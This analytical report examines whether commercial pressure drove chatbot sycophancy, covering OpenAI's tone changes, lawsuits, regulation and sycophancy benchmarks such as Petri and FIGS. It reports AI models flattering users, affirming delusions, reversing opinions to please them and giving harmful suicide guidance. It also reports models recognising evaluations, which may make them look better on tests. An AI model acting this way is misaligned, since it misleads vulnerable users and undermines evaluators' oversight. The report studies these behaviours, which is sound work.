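In January OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, and less than three weeks later it made the same model more measured, so the changes do not run steadily toward more warmth. Users have also complained of both too much warmth and too little. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reports that the December controls arrived while some people were finding GPT-5.2 rude or sassy. This is roughly what one would expect if users prefer moderate warmth and the company keeps overshooting in both directions.

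The March change to teasers suggests that OpenAI cared about more than the length of conversations, since a reply that ends by promising three more secrets presumably keeps some people talking. OpenAI may have judged that annoying users would hurt its business more in the long run, or it may have thought the habit was bad for them. The notes do not establish which. They also include no sycophancy scores, so outsiders cannot tell from the notes whether the friendlier models kept GPT-5's improvement.

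OpenAI kept trying to make ChatGPT more likeable into the summer. Android Authority reported a later update that, in the company's words, made GPT-5.5 Instant "more fun to talk to". OpenAI also made its transitions gentler. When it replaced the default model in May 2026, it let paying users keep GPT-5.3 Instant for three months, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026).

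By November 2026 the emphasis had moved away from personality. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the models as "a new standard for professional work", with sections on coding, computer use and cybersecurity but none on personality. The documented change in manner is modest. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, reports that OpenAI's guide for developers describes GPT-6.2 Astra as more concise by default and suggests reconsidering old instructions to be brief. According to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, early testers complained about unproductive loops, work that stopped too soon and confusing replies rather than coldness. OpenAI replied that some of them had missed last-minute improvements, but conceded that the experience could still be better.

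### Attachment is not a taste for flattery

Replika's users were protesting the loss of erotic role-play, and many ChatGPT users the loss of a tool whose habits they knew. Neither group was asking for a chatbot that would agree with false statements, so these protests do not show that the public demands sycophancy. In an online discussion begun by Adam Newgas, one participant wrote that OpenAI could learn either that sycophancy is terrifying and best avoided, or that much of a model's popularity depends on it. The second lesson goes further than the evidence.

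Users who prefer flattery will reward any new model that supplies more of it, whereas users attached to a particular persona want it to stay as it is and may object if a company makes it more flattering. Attachment therefore mostly slows change. It makes a sycophantic model harder to correct, and would make a candid model harder to turn sycophantic if users had grown attached to that one first.

The two are partly related, because people probably become attached to warm, validating chatbots more easily than to brusque ones. The Replika experiments fit this, since coldness upset participants far more than a technical improvement did. But the cold companion rejected its user outright. De Freitas and colleagues did not test one that stayed affectionate but began to disagree more, which is the change a company would want to make to reduce sycophancy without losing customers.

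OpenAI's record suggests that this may be possible. Under pressure, it changed the tone and restored access to the old model, but according to its own tests it kept the reduction in sycophancy. If those tests are right, commercial pressure was much stronger for friendliness than for agreement. The experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues gives reason for doubt, because training models to sound warmer also made them defer more to false beliefs. OpenAI could remove much of the doubt by publishing scores on the same sycophancy test for every model since GPT-5.

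Companies can also offer settings, which let a minority that likes warmth have it without changing anyone else's chatbot. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, argued in November 2025 that with more than 800 million users, ChatGPT had moved past a single approach for everyone (*OpenAI walks a tricky tightrope with GPT-5.1’s eight new personalities*). Luka had also preserved variety when it restored the old Replika only for existing customers.

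But a personality setting may not reproduce the old model well. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, system prompts affect a model's output less than post-training does. A preset that works largely through instructions can make a new model friendlier without making it respond as GPT-4o did. This helps to explain why so many protesters said GPT-4o had no equivalent. Keeping the old model available avoids this problem, but the company then has to maintain it, and the model's faults remain.

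Letting users choose a personality also sorts them into groups, and the group that picks the warmest one may include people who are lonely or easily led. Williams and colleagues showed in simulation that a model can treat a susceptible minority badly while its average behaviour looks fine. OpenAI said that all four personalities it launched with GPT-5 met its internal standard for sycophancy. Meeting that standard would protect the people most at risk only if the company tested each personality on the kind of people who choose it, in the long, personal conversations they have with it.

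## Competitive pressure inside companies, and pressure against flattery

Users complained that GPT-5 had a colder tone than GPT-4o, the model it replaced. In October 2025, two months after the replacement, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "code orange", an internal alert about an urgent problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that he told OpenAI employees the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

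Four employees who could read the message described it to the reporters. Their account is unusually direct evidence that managers at an AI company saw a link between a chatbot's manner and its growth. It is less clear what managers wanted staff to do. People had several complaints about GPT-5, including short answers and tight usage limits, and any of these could explain why it failed to connect with users. The goal was to reach a certain number of users, which staff could pursue through a warmer persona, a faster app or a better image generator.

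OpenAI had not always measured success this way. Turley hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT, and he recalls that researchers asked why it mattered. OpenAI now describes its aim as "healthy engagement" and argues that people come back because the product is useful. That is a reasonable argument for a tool that writes code or drafts letters. But when OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people for a month, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study does not show that heavy use harms people, since lonely people may use ChatGPT more, but it does mean that a 5 percent rise in daily users is not by itself a sign that users are better off.

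### Three alarms in 2025

*As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), a repost of a Wall Street Journal report, describes two more alarms. The earliest came in the spring of 2025, when OpenAI declared a code orange over sycophancy and devoted more resources to understanding and reducing it. The last was the "code red" that Sam Altman declared in December, after Google's Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI's models on LMArena. The table shows how OpenAI then changed ChatGPT's manner.

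| Alarm | Reason | Next documented changes in manner |
|---|---|---|
| Code orange, spring 2025 | Sycophancy | GPT-5, less agreeable (August) |
| Code orange, October 2025 | Competition, and a safer chatbot that was not connecting | GPT-5.1, warmer (November) |
| Code red, December 2025 | Google's gains | Controls for warmth and enthusiasm (December), then a more conversational GPT-5.2 Instant (January) |

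Each change fits the alarm before it, but the timing is weak evidence that the alarm caused the change. OpenAI had already made GPT-5 warmer in August, a week after launching it, so the October alarm may only have reinforced a change that was under way. The company also kept working on safety that month, when it updated GPT-5 and reported 65 percent fewer responses that broke its guidance on mental health.

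Altman used that progress to justify looser limits. In mid-October he announced that OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", so ChatGPT could act more like a friend again. He also promised erotica for verified adults. Gizmodo, a technology news site, places this announcement alongside the code orange. Better safeguards and the wish for more users were both reasons to make the chatbot friendlier that month, and the published record doesn't show which of them decided the matter.

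### "Better use of user signals"

In the December memo, Altman told staff to put projects such as the Sora video generator aside for eight weeks and improve ChatGPT. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button as Sam Altman Declares ‘Code Red’* (2025), he wanted ChatGPT to be more personalised, answer faster and more reliably, and handle a wider range of questions. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) adds that he asked employees to delay work on advertising and autonomous agents.

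Altman's first priority, however, was to improve the model through "better use of user signals", and his example of success was reaching the top of LMArena. Eight months earlier, OpenAI teams had examined the withdrawn April update and concluded that they had given too much weight to conversations users liked. He still had a commercial reason to return to that method. One person who had worked on GPT-4o told the Journal that training on users' side-by-side choices had produced a "wow" increase in daily use, well beyond mere statistical significance.

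Engineers could make "better use" of ratings without relying on them more, by filtering out those that reward flattery or counting only those from tasks with a checkable answer. But the Journal understood Altman to be asking for greater reliance on such signals, and the LMArena example supports that reading because the site ranks models by the same kind of choice. A better model would also climb the leaderboard, so the goal did not require anyone to build a more flattering one.

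OpenAI replied that it balances user feedback with expert review, several safety systems and extensive testing, which lets it "improve ChatGPT's warmth without it becoming overly agreeable". It also said it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from influencing later models too strongly. Both statements are plausible, but neither includes the weight that user feedback now gets, which can strongly affect how agreeable a model is.

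Expert review also protects users only if managers act on it, and they did not do so before the April update. The Journal reports that in December executives overruled employees who wanted more time to improve GPT-5.2 before its release. Those employees may not have been worried about sycophancy, but their case shows how hard it is to get a release delayed when companies are racing each other.

### Meta, Character.AI and the others

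Former OpenAI employees say the tension is old. In 2020 the company supplied the language model behind the companion app Replika, and OpenAI staff argued about whether it should. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher there, tested the model on questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". OpenAI eventually parted ways with Replika, giving up a customer.

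Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes internal Meta documents from a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general. In them, safety staff warned that the company's AI companions could have sexual conversations, and Mark Zuckerberg approved access for minors. According to a February 2024 meeting summary quoted by the Philippine broadcaster DZRH, he thought Meta should be "less restrictive than proposed". A month later, employees wrote in messages that he had rejected parental controls for the chatbots. Meta responds that the same documents show him directing that explicit chatbots should not be available to younger users.

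These documents show a chief executive personally deciding how a chatbot may behave, against the advice of his safety staff. They are weaker evidence of competitive pressure. The reason recorded at the meeting was "choice and non-censorship", and the passages Reuters quotes include no usage figures. Meta's published experiments on its AI characters are better evidence that usage guides its decisions. Neither source shows Meta choosing a model because the model agreed with people.

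Character.AI's product is the personas of the fictional characters its customers talk to, so it should face this pressure most strongly. Yet in November 2025, after lawsuits and questions from regulators, it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, even though this meant giving up some of its most devoted users. The change restricted who could have these conversations and did not alter how the characters talked.

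The evidence on Google and Anthropic is mostly about their products and sales, so it is hard to say whether their managers had similar arguments. Anthropic built a test for sycophancy in 2022, about three years before OpenAI made such a test part of its launch checks. Claude did not yet have many customers, so commercial demand is unlikely to be why Anthropic built it.

### Advertising

OpenAI delayed advertising only briefly. Goldman (2026), in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*, reports that OpenAI announced its first test on 16 January, two days after Google said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app. OpenAI says the ads help pay for its Free and low-cost Go tiers. Users can avoid them by buying a Plus or Pro subscription, or by accepting a smaller daily allowance on the Free tier.

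Advertising gives a company a new reason to keep people talking. A subscriber who chats for an extra hour pays the same fee and uses more computing power, so the extra hour benefits the company only if it makes them more likely to renew. With ads, a longer conversation can bring in money directly. This incentive is strongest for people who pay little or nothing, who are the majority of users. If flattery keeps them talking, ads make it more profitable.

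In its advertising principles, OpenAI promises not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. In March 2026 it cut back the teasers in GPT-5.3 Instant's replies, which is consistent with that promise. No published test compares ChatGPT's sycophancy with and without ads, and comparing tiers would not isolate the effect of ads, because people who pay use the product differently. Advertising has changed the incentive, but so far no one has documented a resulting change in a model.

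### Did warmth win customers?

If users chose chatbots mainly for their warmth, ChatGPT should have lost users when it became colder and regained them when it became warmer. The usage figures for late 2025 loosely fit this pattern, but the rest of the market was changing at the same time.

Gemini's monthly users rose from 450 million in July to 650 million in October. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August, so some of the new users may have left ChatGPT because they found GPT-5 cold. But that same month Google released Nano Banana, an image generator that became hugely popular, and the Gemini app briefly overtook ChatGPT at the top of the app store. Some of the new Gemini users may also still use ChatGPT.

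Gemini 3 came out in November, so it cannot explain growth up to October, though it may well explain what happened next. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, wrote that after using ChatGPT every day for three years, he had spent two hours with Gemini 3 and was not going back. He praised the leap in ability and did not mention the model's personality.

The figures after OpenAI made its models warmer are no easier to interpret. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relays that ChatGPT missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, although GPT-5.1 had become warmer in November. OpenAI also missed several monthly sales targets in 2026 after Anthropic gained ground in coding and among businesses. A warmer persona evidently was not enough to reach these goals, but it could still have helped, since nobody knows how many people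 would have left a colder ChatGPT.

The best sign that a model's manner affects how much people use it comes from inside OpenAI. According to people who worked on GPT-4o, early versions trained heavily on users' choices were hardly better at science or reasoning on internal tests, but one did far better than expected when OpenAI entered it anonymously on LMArena. If the later increase in daily use had the same cause, something other than measured ability brought people back. It could have been flattery, but it could equally have been clearer explanations or a more convenient format, which tests of scientific knowledge don't measure.

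### Ridicule

Public ridicule produced the fastest documented change in a model. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in April 2025, one user mockingly asked it about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and it replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

The version OpenAI restored, known internally as GG, was also too sycophantic, as Altman's description of "the last couple of" updates implies. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because it had improved at mathematics, science and coding, and an older version would have lost those gains. Geneticists call it hitchhiking when a trait spreads because it happens to be inherited together with a useful one. Hitchhiking also limits what ridicule can do. OpenAI removed the extravagant flattery of April after users laughed at it, but the milder flattery of March stayed for months because it came with those gains.

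### Lawsuits

Courts give weight to rare and severe harm, which has little effect on ratings and A/B test results. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07 percent of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is about 560,000 people. Nobody knows how many of them would have been ill anyway, and OpenAI disputes that the chatbot has been shown to play a role.

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI. Raine, who was 16, had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before killing himself. The company acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, and it introduced parental controls in September. In October it released an update that it said made GPT-5 better at recognising distress and calming a conversation. OpenAI had begun some of this work before the lawsuit.

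The lawsuit cannot explain the large fall in sycophancy between GPT-4o and GPT-5, because OpenAI launched GPT-5 almost three weeks before the Raines sued. The spring alarm and the embarrassment of April are better explanations. Social Media Victims Law Center's *Read the latest updates on social media addiction lawsuits in 2026* describes seven more lawsuits, filed in November 2025, that allege OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. OpenAI retired GPT-4o three months later and gave other reasons. Legal risk may have made the company less willing to bring the model back a second time, but that is a guess.

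### State attorneys general

State officials first focused on children. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic, about chatbots that had sexual conversations with minors, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025).

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI makes money when ChatGPT affirms whatever users tell it, because they then talk for longer, supply more training data and buy more expensive subscriptions. Its most concrete example is Allan Brooks, who came to believe he had made a mathematical breakthrough. ChatGPT told him he would need a paid subscription to develop the theory further, and he bought one immediately. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher,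 examined the conversations and found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86 percent of its messages and flattered him in 91 percent.

This case shows that flattery can lead to a sale, but a single sale doesn't show that the company uses flattery as a strategy. Florida's other evidence on this point is similarly indirect. The state cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". The right answer to many questions is yes, so the ratio alone doesn't measure sycophancy. The state also claims that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be sycophantic to hold people's attention, but it relies here on press reports and outside studies, which cannot establish what the designers intended.

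A subpoena could fill that gap. On 12 June New York's attorney general, acting for a coalition of 42 states, subpoenaed OpenAI for records on how it keeps users engaged and on its models' sycophancy (eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). If those records include the results of the April A/B test, they would show how much usage OpenAI expected to gain. The company had filed to sell shares to the public only days before, as Condon (2026) notes in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, which gave it a strong reason to cooperate or settle.

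On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states treat sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulates users to increase engagement. The main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. A company can partly answer that charge by changing its advertising and warnings without changing the model. But the states are also asking the courts to order changes to how ChatGPT operates, along with penalties and damages, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

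The threat is credible because Meta had just given in to a similar one. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to an $18 billion settlement and stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stricter safeguards and parental controls, that same month. The states' pressure may have hastened this product, but it covers only one group of users, and OpenAI has not tied any change in the sycophancy of its ordinary models to the states' demands.

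### The Federal Trade Commission and new laws

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has been looking into companion chatbots since September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test these products and how they make money from engagement. The orders did not require the companies to change their models. Character.AI banned open-ended chats for minors two months later, but it was also facing lawsuits then.

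California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and at least every three hours they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. ChatGPT was already suggesting breaks in November 2025, so for OpenAI the law partly turned an existing practice into a duty. That still has some value, because a company can no longer drop the practice when a competitor does without it. But the law sets no standard for agreement or praise, so a chatbot could give every required reminder and still flatter its users. Legislators would find such a standard hard to write while researchers still measure sycophancy in several incompatible ways.

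### Business buyers

A company that buys a model to check contracts or write software loses money when the model approves a mistake. Its managers can also measure the loss, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel may never learn that the advice was bad. Business demand should therefore favour candour more reliably than consumer demand.

Anthropic's success fits this idea. By December 2025 it was slightly ahead of OpenAI among corporate customers, and Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’* attributes its gains to a reputation as the "safer, more predictable" supplier. But its models were also very good at writing code, and buyers may have chosen them mainly for that. No published sales figures separate the two reasons. Having business customers also doesn't guarantee that a company's models will be candid in private conversations, since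 Claude Opus 4 too tended to go along with users who seemed delusional.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's chief operating officer believed the code red would force the company to focus. Rivals were then challenging OpenAI on technical ability and competing with it for business customers. Executives hoped GPT-5.2 would appeal to those customers in particular, and by November 2026 OpenAI was presenting its new models as tools for professional work.

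The clearest fall in sycophancy alongside a shift towards business customers was at xAI, between Grok 4.1, which the company had promoted for its personality, and Grok 4.20. But the fall came before xAI began to promote Grok mainly for coding and office work, so business demand may have helped keep sycophancy low without causing the first and largest reduction.

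## Has the market as a whole become more sycophantic?

The best-known cases of sycophancy attracted attention because something went wrong. If a model had become slightly more flattering without anyone noticing, there would have been no rollback, lawsuit or leaked memo. To find out whether chatbots in general have changed, researchers have to give the same test to many models released at different times.

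### The same 60 messages for 102 models

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann ran the largest test of this kind. Alongside their experiment with paid decisions, they tested 102 other models from 17 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and xAI. The newest models, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1, powered the leading chatbots in September 2026.

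Each model received the same 60 opening messages, two for each of the 30 decision problems. In one pair, the user has to split $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, and leans toward savings in one message and toward the fund in the other. Claude Sonnet 4 then counted the considerations in each reply that supported the user's leaning and those that opposed it. For example, a reply to someone who prefers savings might mention peace of mind and the fund's risk of short-term losses, but also the fund's higher expected return. Two of those three considerations support the user's leaning, so the reply's supporting share is 67 percent.

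Using both leanings makes the test fairer. A model that always recommends savings will support one user and oppose the other, so it will average about 50 percent. Only a model that changes its arguments to suit the user will score well above that.

All 102 models gave more considerations supporting the user's leaning than opposing it. Separate ratings showed that, on average, each model also agreed with users and flattered them. But all were less sycophantic than the version of the chatbot that Conlon and Schwardmann had told to make people feel confident in their leaning, so companies could make their models much more flattering than they are.

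The first few models were moderately less sycophantic than later ones. Since 2024, however, the supporting share has fallen by 0.24 percentage points a year, which is not a statistically significant change (p = 0.766). The ratings of flattery and agreement show no significant trend either.

Noisy data can also hide a real trend. The published p-value implies a margin of error of about 1.6 points a year, so the true trend could plausibly be anything from a fall of 1.8 points a year to a rise of 1.3. Even a rise of 1.3 points a year would have added less than 4 points between the start of 2024 and September 2026, whereas the instruction to make people feel confident added 15 points in the experiment. The survey is therefore good evidence against a large general rise in this kind of sycophancy, but not against a small one.

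### How the survey could miss a rise

The survey counts every model equally, however many users it has. Suppose one of 100 models has half of all users, and its supporting share rises by 10 points while the others stay the same. The average across models rises by 0.1 points, but the average across users rises by 5. The flat trend therefore describes what companies offer, and what people experience could have changed much more.

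Conlon and Schwardmann also used programming interfaces to test the models and gave them all the same short system prompt, which described a friendly conversation and asked for replies of about two sentences. This makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out the system prompts and stored memories that shape consumer apps. The survey could therefore miss a trend in the apps, because a model can behave better or worse in an app than through its programming interface, as Kirgis and colleagues found for ChatGPT. Conlon and Schwardmann did include replies from ChatGPT itself, but replies from one product at one time cannot show a trend.

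Models that companies had already withdrawn are missing too, including the GPT-4o update of April 2025. If companies tend to withdraw their most flattering models, the older ones that remain will make the earlier market look less sycophantic than it was, and a decline in sycophancy could look like no change.

Testing only the first reply is less of a problem than it might seem. In the experiment, the ordinary chatbot's supporting share was 64 percent in first replies and 62 percent in whole conversations. But those conversations lasted about three minutes, and the participants were not trying to wear the chatbot down. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users who kept pressing for the answer they wanted. Each conversation contained five chatbot replies, and 94 percent of the failures that the judge cited came after the first. If failures had been spread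 evenly, 80 percent would have come after the first reply, so sycophancy did increase under pressure, but by less than the 94 percent figure alone suggests.

A more serious limitation is that most of the 30 problems concern money or other economic choices, while people's votes favour agreement most strongly on moral and personal subjects. Pulipaka and colleagues found the most failures in conversations about family and friends, and the fewest in science and technology. If companies had made their models more flattering about quarrels and relationships but not about investments, this survey would probably have missed it.

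The grading adds some uncertainty. Four research assistants checked 160 conversations from the experiment. The AI grader agreed with them on 79 percent of judgements about whether a consideration was present, while the assistants agreed with one another on 73 percent. But Anthropic withdrew the original grader, Claude Sonnet 4, during the project, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the models added after April 2026. If Sonnet 4.5 counts considerations differently, it could create an apparent change among the newest models or hide a real one.

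The grader also found no considerations in 26.9 percent of cases, and Conlon and Schwardmann set these to 50 percent. This pulls every model's score toward 50 percent. A model whose other replies averaged 66 percent would score about 62 percent. If newer models answer more often with a question or a neutral remark, the adjustment could also hide greater sycophancy in the replies that take a side.

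Some evidence suggests that models have become more neutral. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) asked three models from 2024 about contested opinions in philosophy, ethics and similar subjects. They agreed with the user less often than ChatGPT-3.5 and other early models had in previous studies, and took a neutral position more often. This apparent fall in sycophancy roughly coincides with a moderate rise in Conlon and Schwardmann's measure. Both can be true, since a model can decline to endorse an opinion and still give mostly supportive advice about a decision.

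### Evidence of a fall

Several other measurements suggest that newer models are less sycophantic. Many come from Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. In Petri, an auditor model receives a short description of a scenario and plays the user and the environment, the target model responds, and a judge model scores the transcript for behaviour such as sycophancy (*Audit tools of the trade*, 2026).

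In the first published results, Anthropic gave its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 the lowest sycophancy score, about 0.007. Claude Opus 3, a much older model, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest, just under 0.04, even though the Google model is fairly recent. The score fell about fivefold between the two Claude models.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) extended the test to 181 scenarios. Two models from different companies took turns as auditor, and three models judged each transcript, which makes favouritism by any one judge less of a concern. Newer generations from the leading companies did better than their predecessors on most of the behaviours Petri scores. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall. These results cover misbehaviour in general, so they are only indirect evidence that sycophancy has fallen.

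The scores do not measure how often a chatbot flatters people in ordinary use, because they depend on how many of the test scenarios encourage flattery. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) notes that Petri's absolute scores change with the mix of scenarios, while comparisons between models remain informative. Petri's results also depend on how capable the auditor is.

Developers' own reports show the clearest falls in sycophancy. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that its 4.5 models scored 70 to 85 percent lower than Claude Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and encouraging delusions. Its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which describes the model's tests at release, calls sycophancy "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, although Anthropic also found slightly more discouraging or dismissive replies. OpenAI reported a similarly large reduction from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Grok's published sycophancy scores rose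 and then fell.

These reports are useful because developers can test models that outsiders can no longer access. But developers choose which tests to publish, and outsiders often cannot repeat them. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concludes that Anthropic overstated how far others could verify its results, and finds similar limitations at OpenAI and Google. Anthropic has since given Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people will see the tool's results as neutral (Anthropic). Independent control helps, but comparing old and new models still requires someone to run the same version of Petri on both.

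Newer models may also do better partly because they recognise tests. Claude Sonnet 5's outputs mentioned that it might be in a test significantly more often than those of earlier models. When Anthropic made Petri's scenarios more realistic, Claude models recognised them as tests about half as often, but most of the models tested misbehaved at about the same rate. Test recognition is therefore less likely to explain the whole improvement, though the evidence is limited because the models still recognised some of the tests.

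### Different tests, different rankings

If these tests measure one underlying trait, they should rank the models in roughly the same order. In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether 17 models would reverse their own opinion to match a user's. They asked each model 30 times whether an everyday choice was good or bad, and kept the topics on which it gave the same answer at least 80 percent of the time. They then asked about those topics again, with a user who preferred the opposite answer. The table compares their results with those from the first Petri audit and the long conversations in FIGS.

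| Test | What counts as sycophancy | Lowest result | Highest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petri, October 2025 | A judge's score for a simulated conversation | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.007 | Claude Opus 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, just under 0.04 |
| Stated preference | The model reverses its opinion to match the user's | Gemini 3 Flash, 5.3% | Mistral 7B, 55.7% |
| FIGS | The model gives in, flatters or slants its advice during five replies | Grok 4.6, 26.2% | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 64.4% |

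Google's Gemini models rank among both the least and the most sycophantic in different tests. The tests covered different versions, so Google may have made later ones more sycophantic, but differences between the tests are at least as likely an explanation. A model can keep its stated opinion when a user mentions a preference once but change it when the user insists for several turns.

The results for Grok 4.6 differ even more. Its developer reported that a confidently wrong user reduced its accuracy by only 0.04 percent, yet it failed 26.2 percent of the FIGS conversations, the lowest rate of the eight models tested. FIGS also penalises undeserved praise, one-sided use of evidence and disproportionate advice. Its scenarios are deliberately difficult. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote two for each combination of topic and behaviour and preferred one that a DeepSeek model had failed. The percentages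 therefore do not measure failure rates in everyday use.

Some older tests have become so easy that they can't detect further progress. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) ran one on recent models, and 22 of the 24 results were zero. Yet in at least 60 percent of cases in a small test of moral judgement, the models told each side of the same dispute that it was not in the wrong. A company that tracked only the older test would conclude that its models were no longer sycophantic.

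Even one company's results can conflict. Anthropic's 4.5 models did very well in its simulated audits, but their large improvement there did not carry over to older conversations that had already gone wrong. When the company had the models take over such conversations partway through, Claude Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately on sycophancy only 10 percent of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5 percent and Haiku 4.5 37 percent.

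Jiang and colleagues found large differences between developers. Models with downloadable weights from Mistral, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma families reversed themselves 30 to 40 percent of the time on average, compared with 12 percent for OpenAI's GPT models and 11 percent for Gemini. Many of the downloadable models were small or old, so the gap may reflect capability more than company policy. The GPT models show no steady improvement. GPT-4.1-mini reversed itself in 6.7 percent of cases, and the family average implies that at least one of the three newer GPT models did so in about 11 percent or more.

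Jiang and colleagues also found that models with higher LMArena scores were less sycophantic. This suggests that voters' liking for agreement does not dominate the rankings, but it does not show that voters dislike sycophancy, because capable models can win votes for many other reasons. The test may also count some reasonable answers as failures, because whether a hobby or a job is good for someone depends partly on what they like. Consistent with this, reversals were much more common on relationships and work (32 percent each) than on the environment (7 percent).

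These measurements do not show a general rise in sycophancy since 2024. On these tests, several companies' newer models were less sycophantic in the behaviours those companies test, models' advice stayed about as one-sided as before, and models differed widely from one another. The tests measure different things, so averaging them into a single trend for the market would be misleading.

### Three explanations for a flat trend

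The simplest explanation for the flat trend is that commercial selection has little effect on sycophancy. Models might be sycophantic for other reasons, such as imitating the example answers that Yang and colleagues studied, and stay that way because nothing makes them more or less so. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Models that had learned only from text rarely abandoned an answer when the user objected, while every version that had been through post-training sometimes did. Companies' training choices therefore matter, but post-training includes much more than learning from users' preferences.

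Alternatively, selection may have largely finished because companies have already raised sycophancy to about the level users like best, as Conlon and Schwardmann suggest. The earliest models scored lower, and participants in the decision experiment showed no demand for extra flattery, which both fit this explanation. However, if all companies had reached the same ideal level, current models should have similar failure rates in FIGS, but the rates range from 26 to 64 percent. Companies may serve customers with different tastes, or users may not notice the behaviour FIGS measures. Either possibility weakens the case for a single level that suits the market.

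The trend could also be flat because developers keep correcting for a pressure toward flattery. In the Price equation, selection would then be positive and the change in transmission negative. If so, sycophancy should rise and fall within a product line, as it did with Grok, and developers should make more progress on the behaviours they measure than on those they don't. Anthropic's recent work on personal advice fits the second prediction. After Anthropic added training data on relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 in that area, and Anthropic saw improvements in other areas too.

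Such corrections show that developers can reduce sycophancy, but not that users' preferences caused it, because companies would also correct sycophancy inherited from training examples. It would be a coincidence if pressure and correction cancelled out across 17 companies, though a flat trend would be less surprising if companies act only when sycophancy becomes noticeable. Each product's sycophancy would then rise and fall while the average stayed about the same.

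Companies can make quick corrections. When Pulipaka and colleagues told the eight models to prioritise accuracy, failure rates fell by 24 to 57 points, but the models also became more likely to ignore or dismiss people's feelings. A prompt that also asked for warmth cut sycophancy by about half or more in the four models tested, without this side effect. However, the researchers had tuned that prompt to their own test. The present level of sycophancy is therefore at least partly a choice, and companies could lower it without making their chatbots cold.

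The next table shows how experiments on live users and measurements during training could separate the three explanations.

| Explanation | Users get a less flattering version | Users get a more flattering version | Effect of training on user feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little selection | Usage stays the same | Usage stays the same | Little change in sycophancy |
| Selection has finished | Usage falls | Usage falls | Sycophancy stays near its present level |
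| Developers offset selection | Usage falls | Usage rises | Sycophancy rises until other training lowers it |

Conlon and Schwardmann found slightly lower demand for a more flattering version of a chatbot, which is evidence against a continuing pressure toward flattery when people use chatbots for practical decisions. Nobody has published an equivalent test for personal conversations, so each explanation could be right for a different use of the same chatbot.

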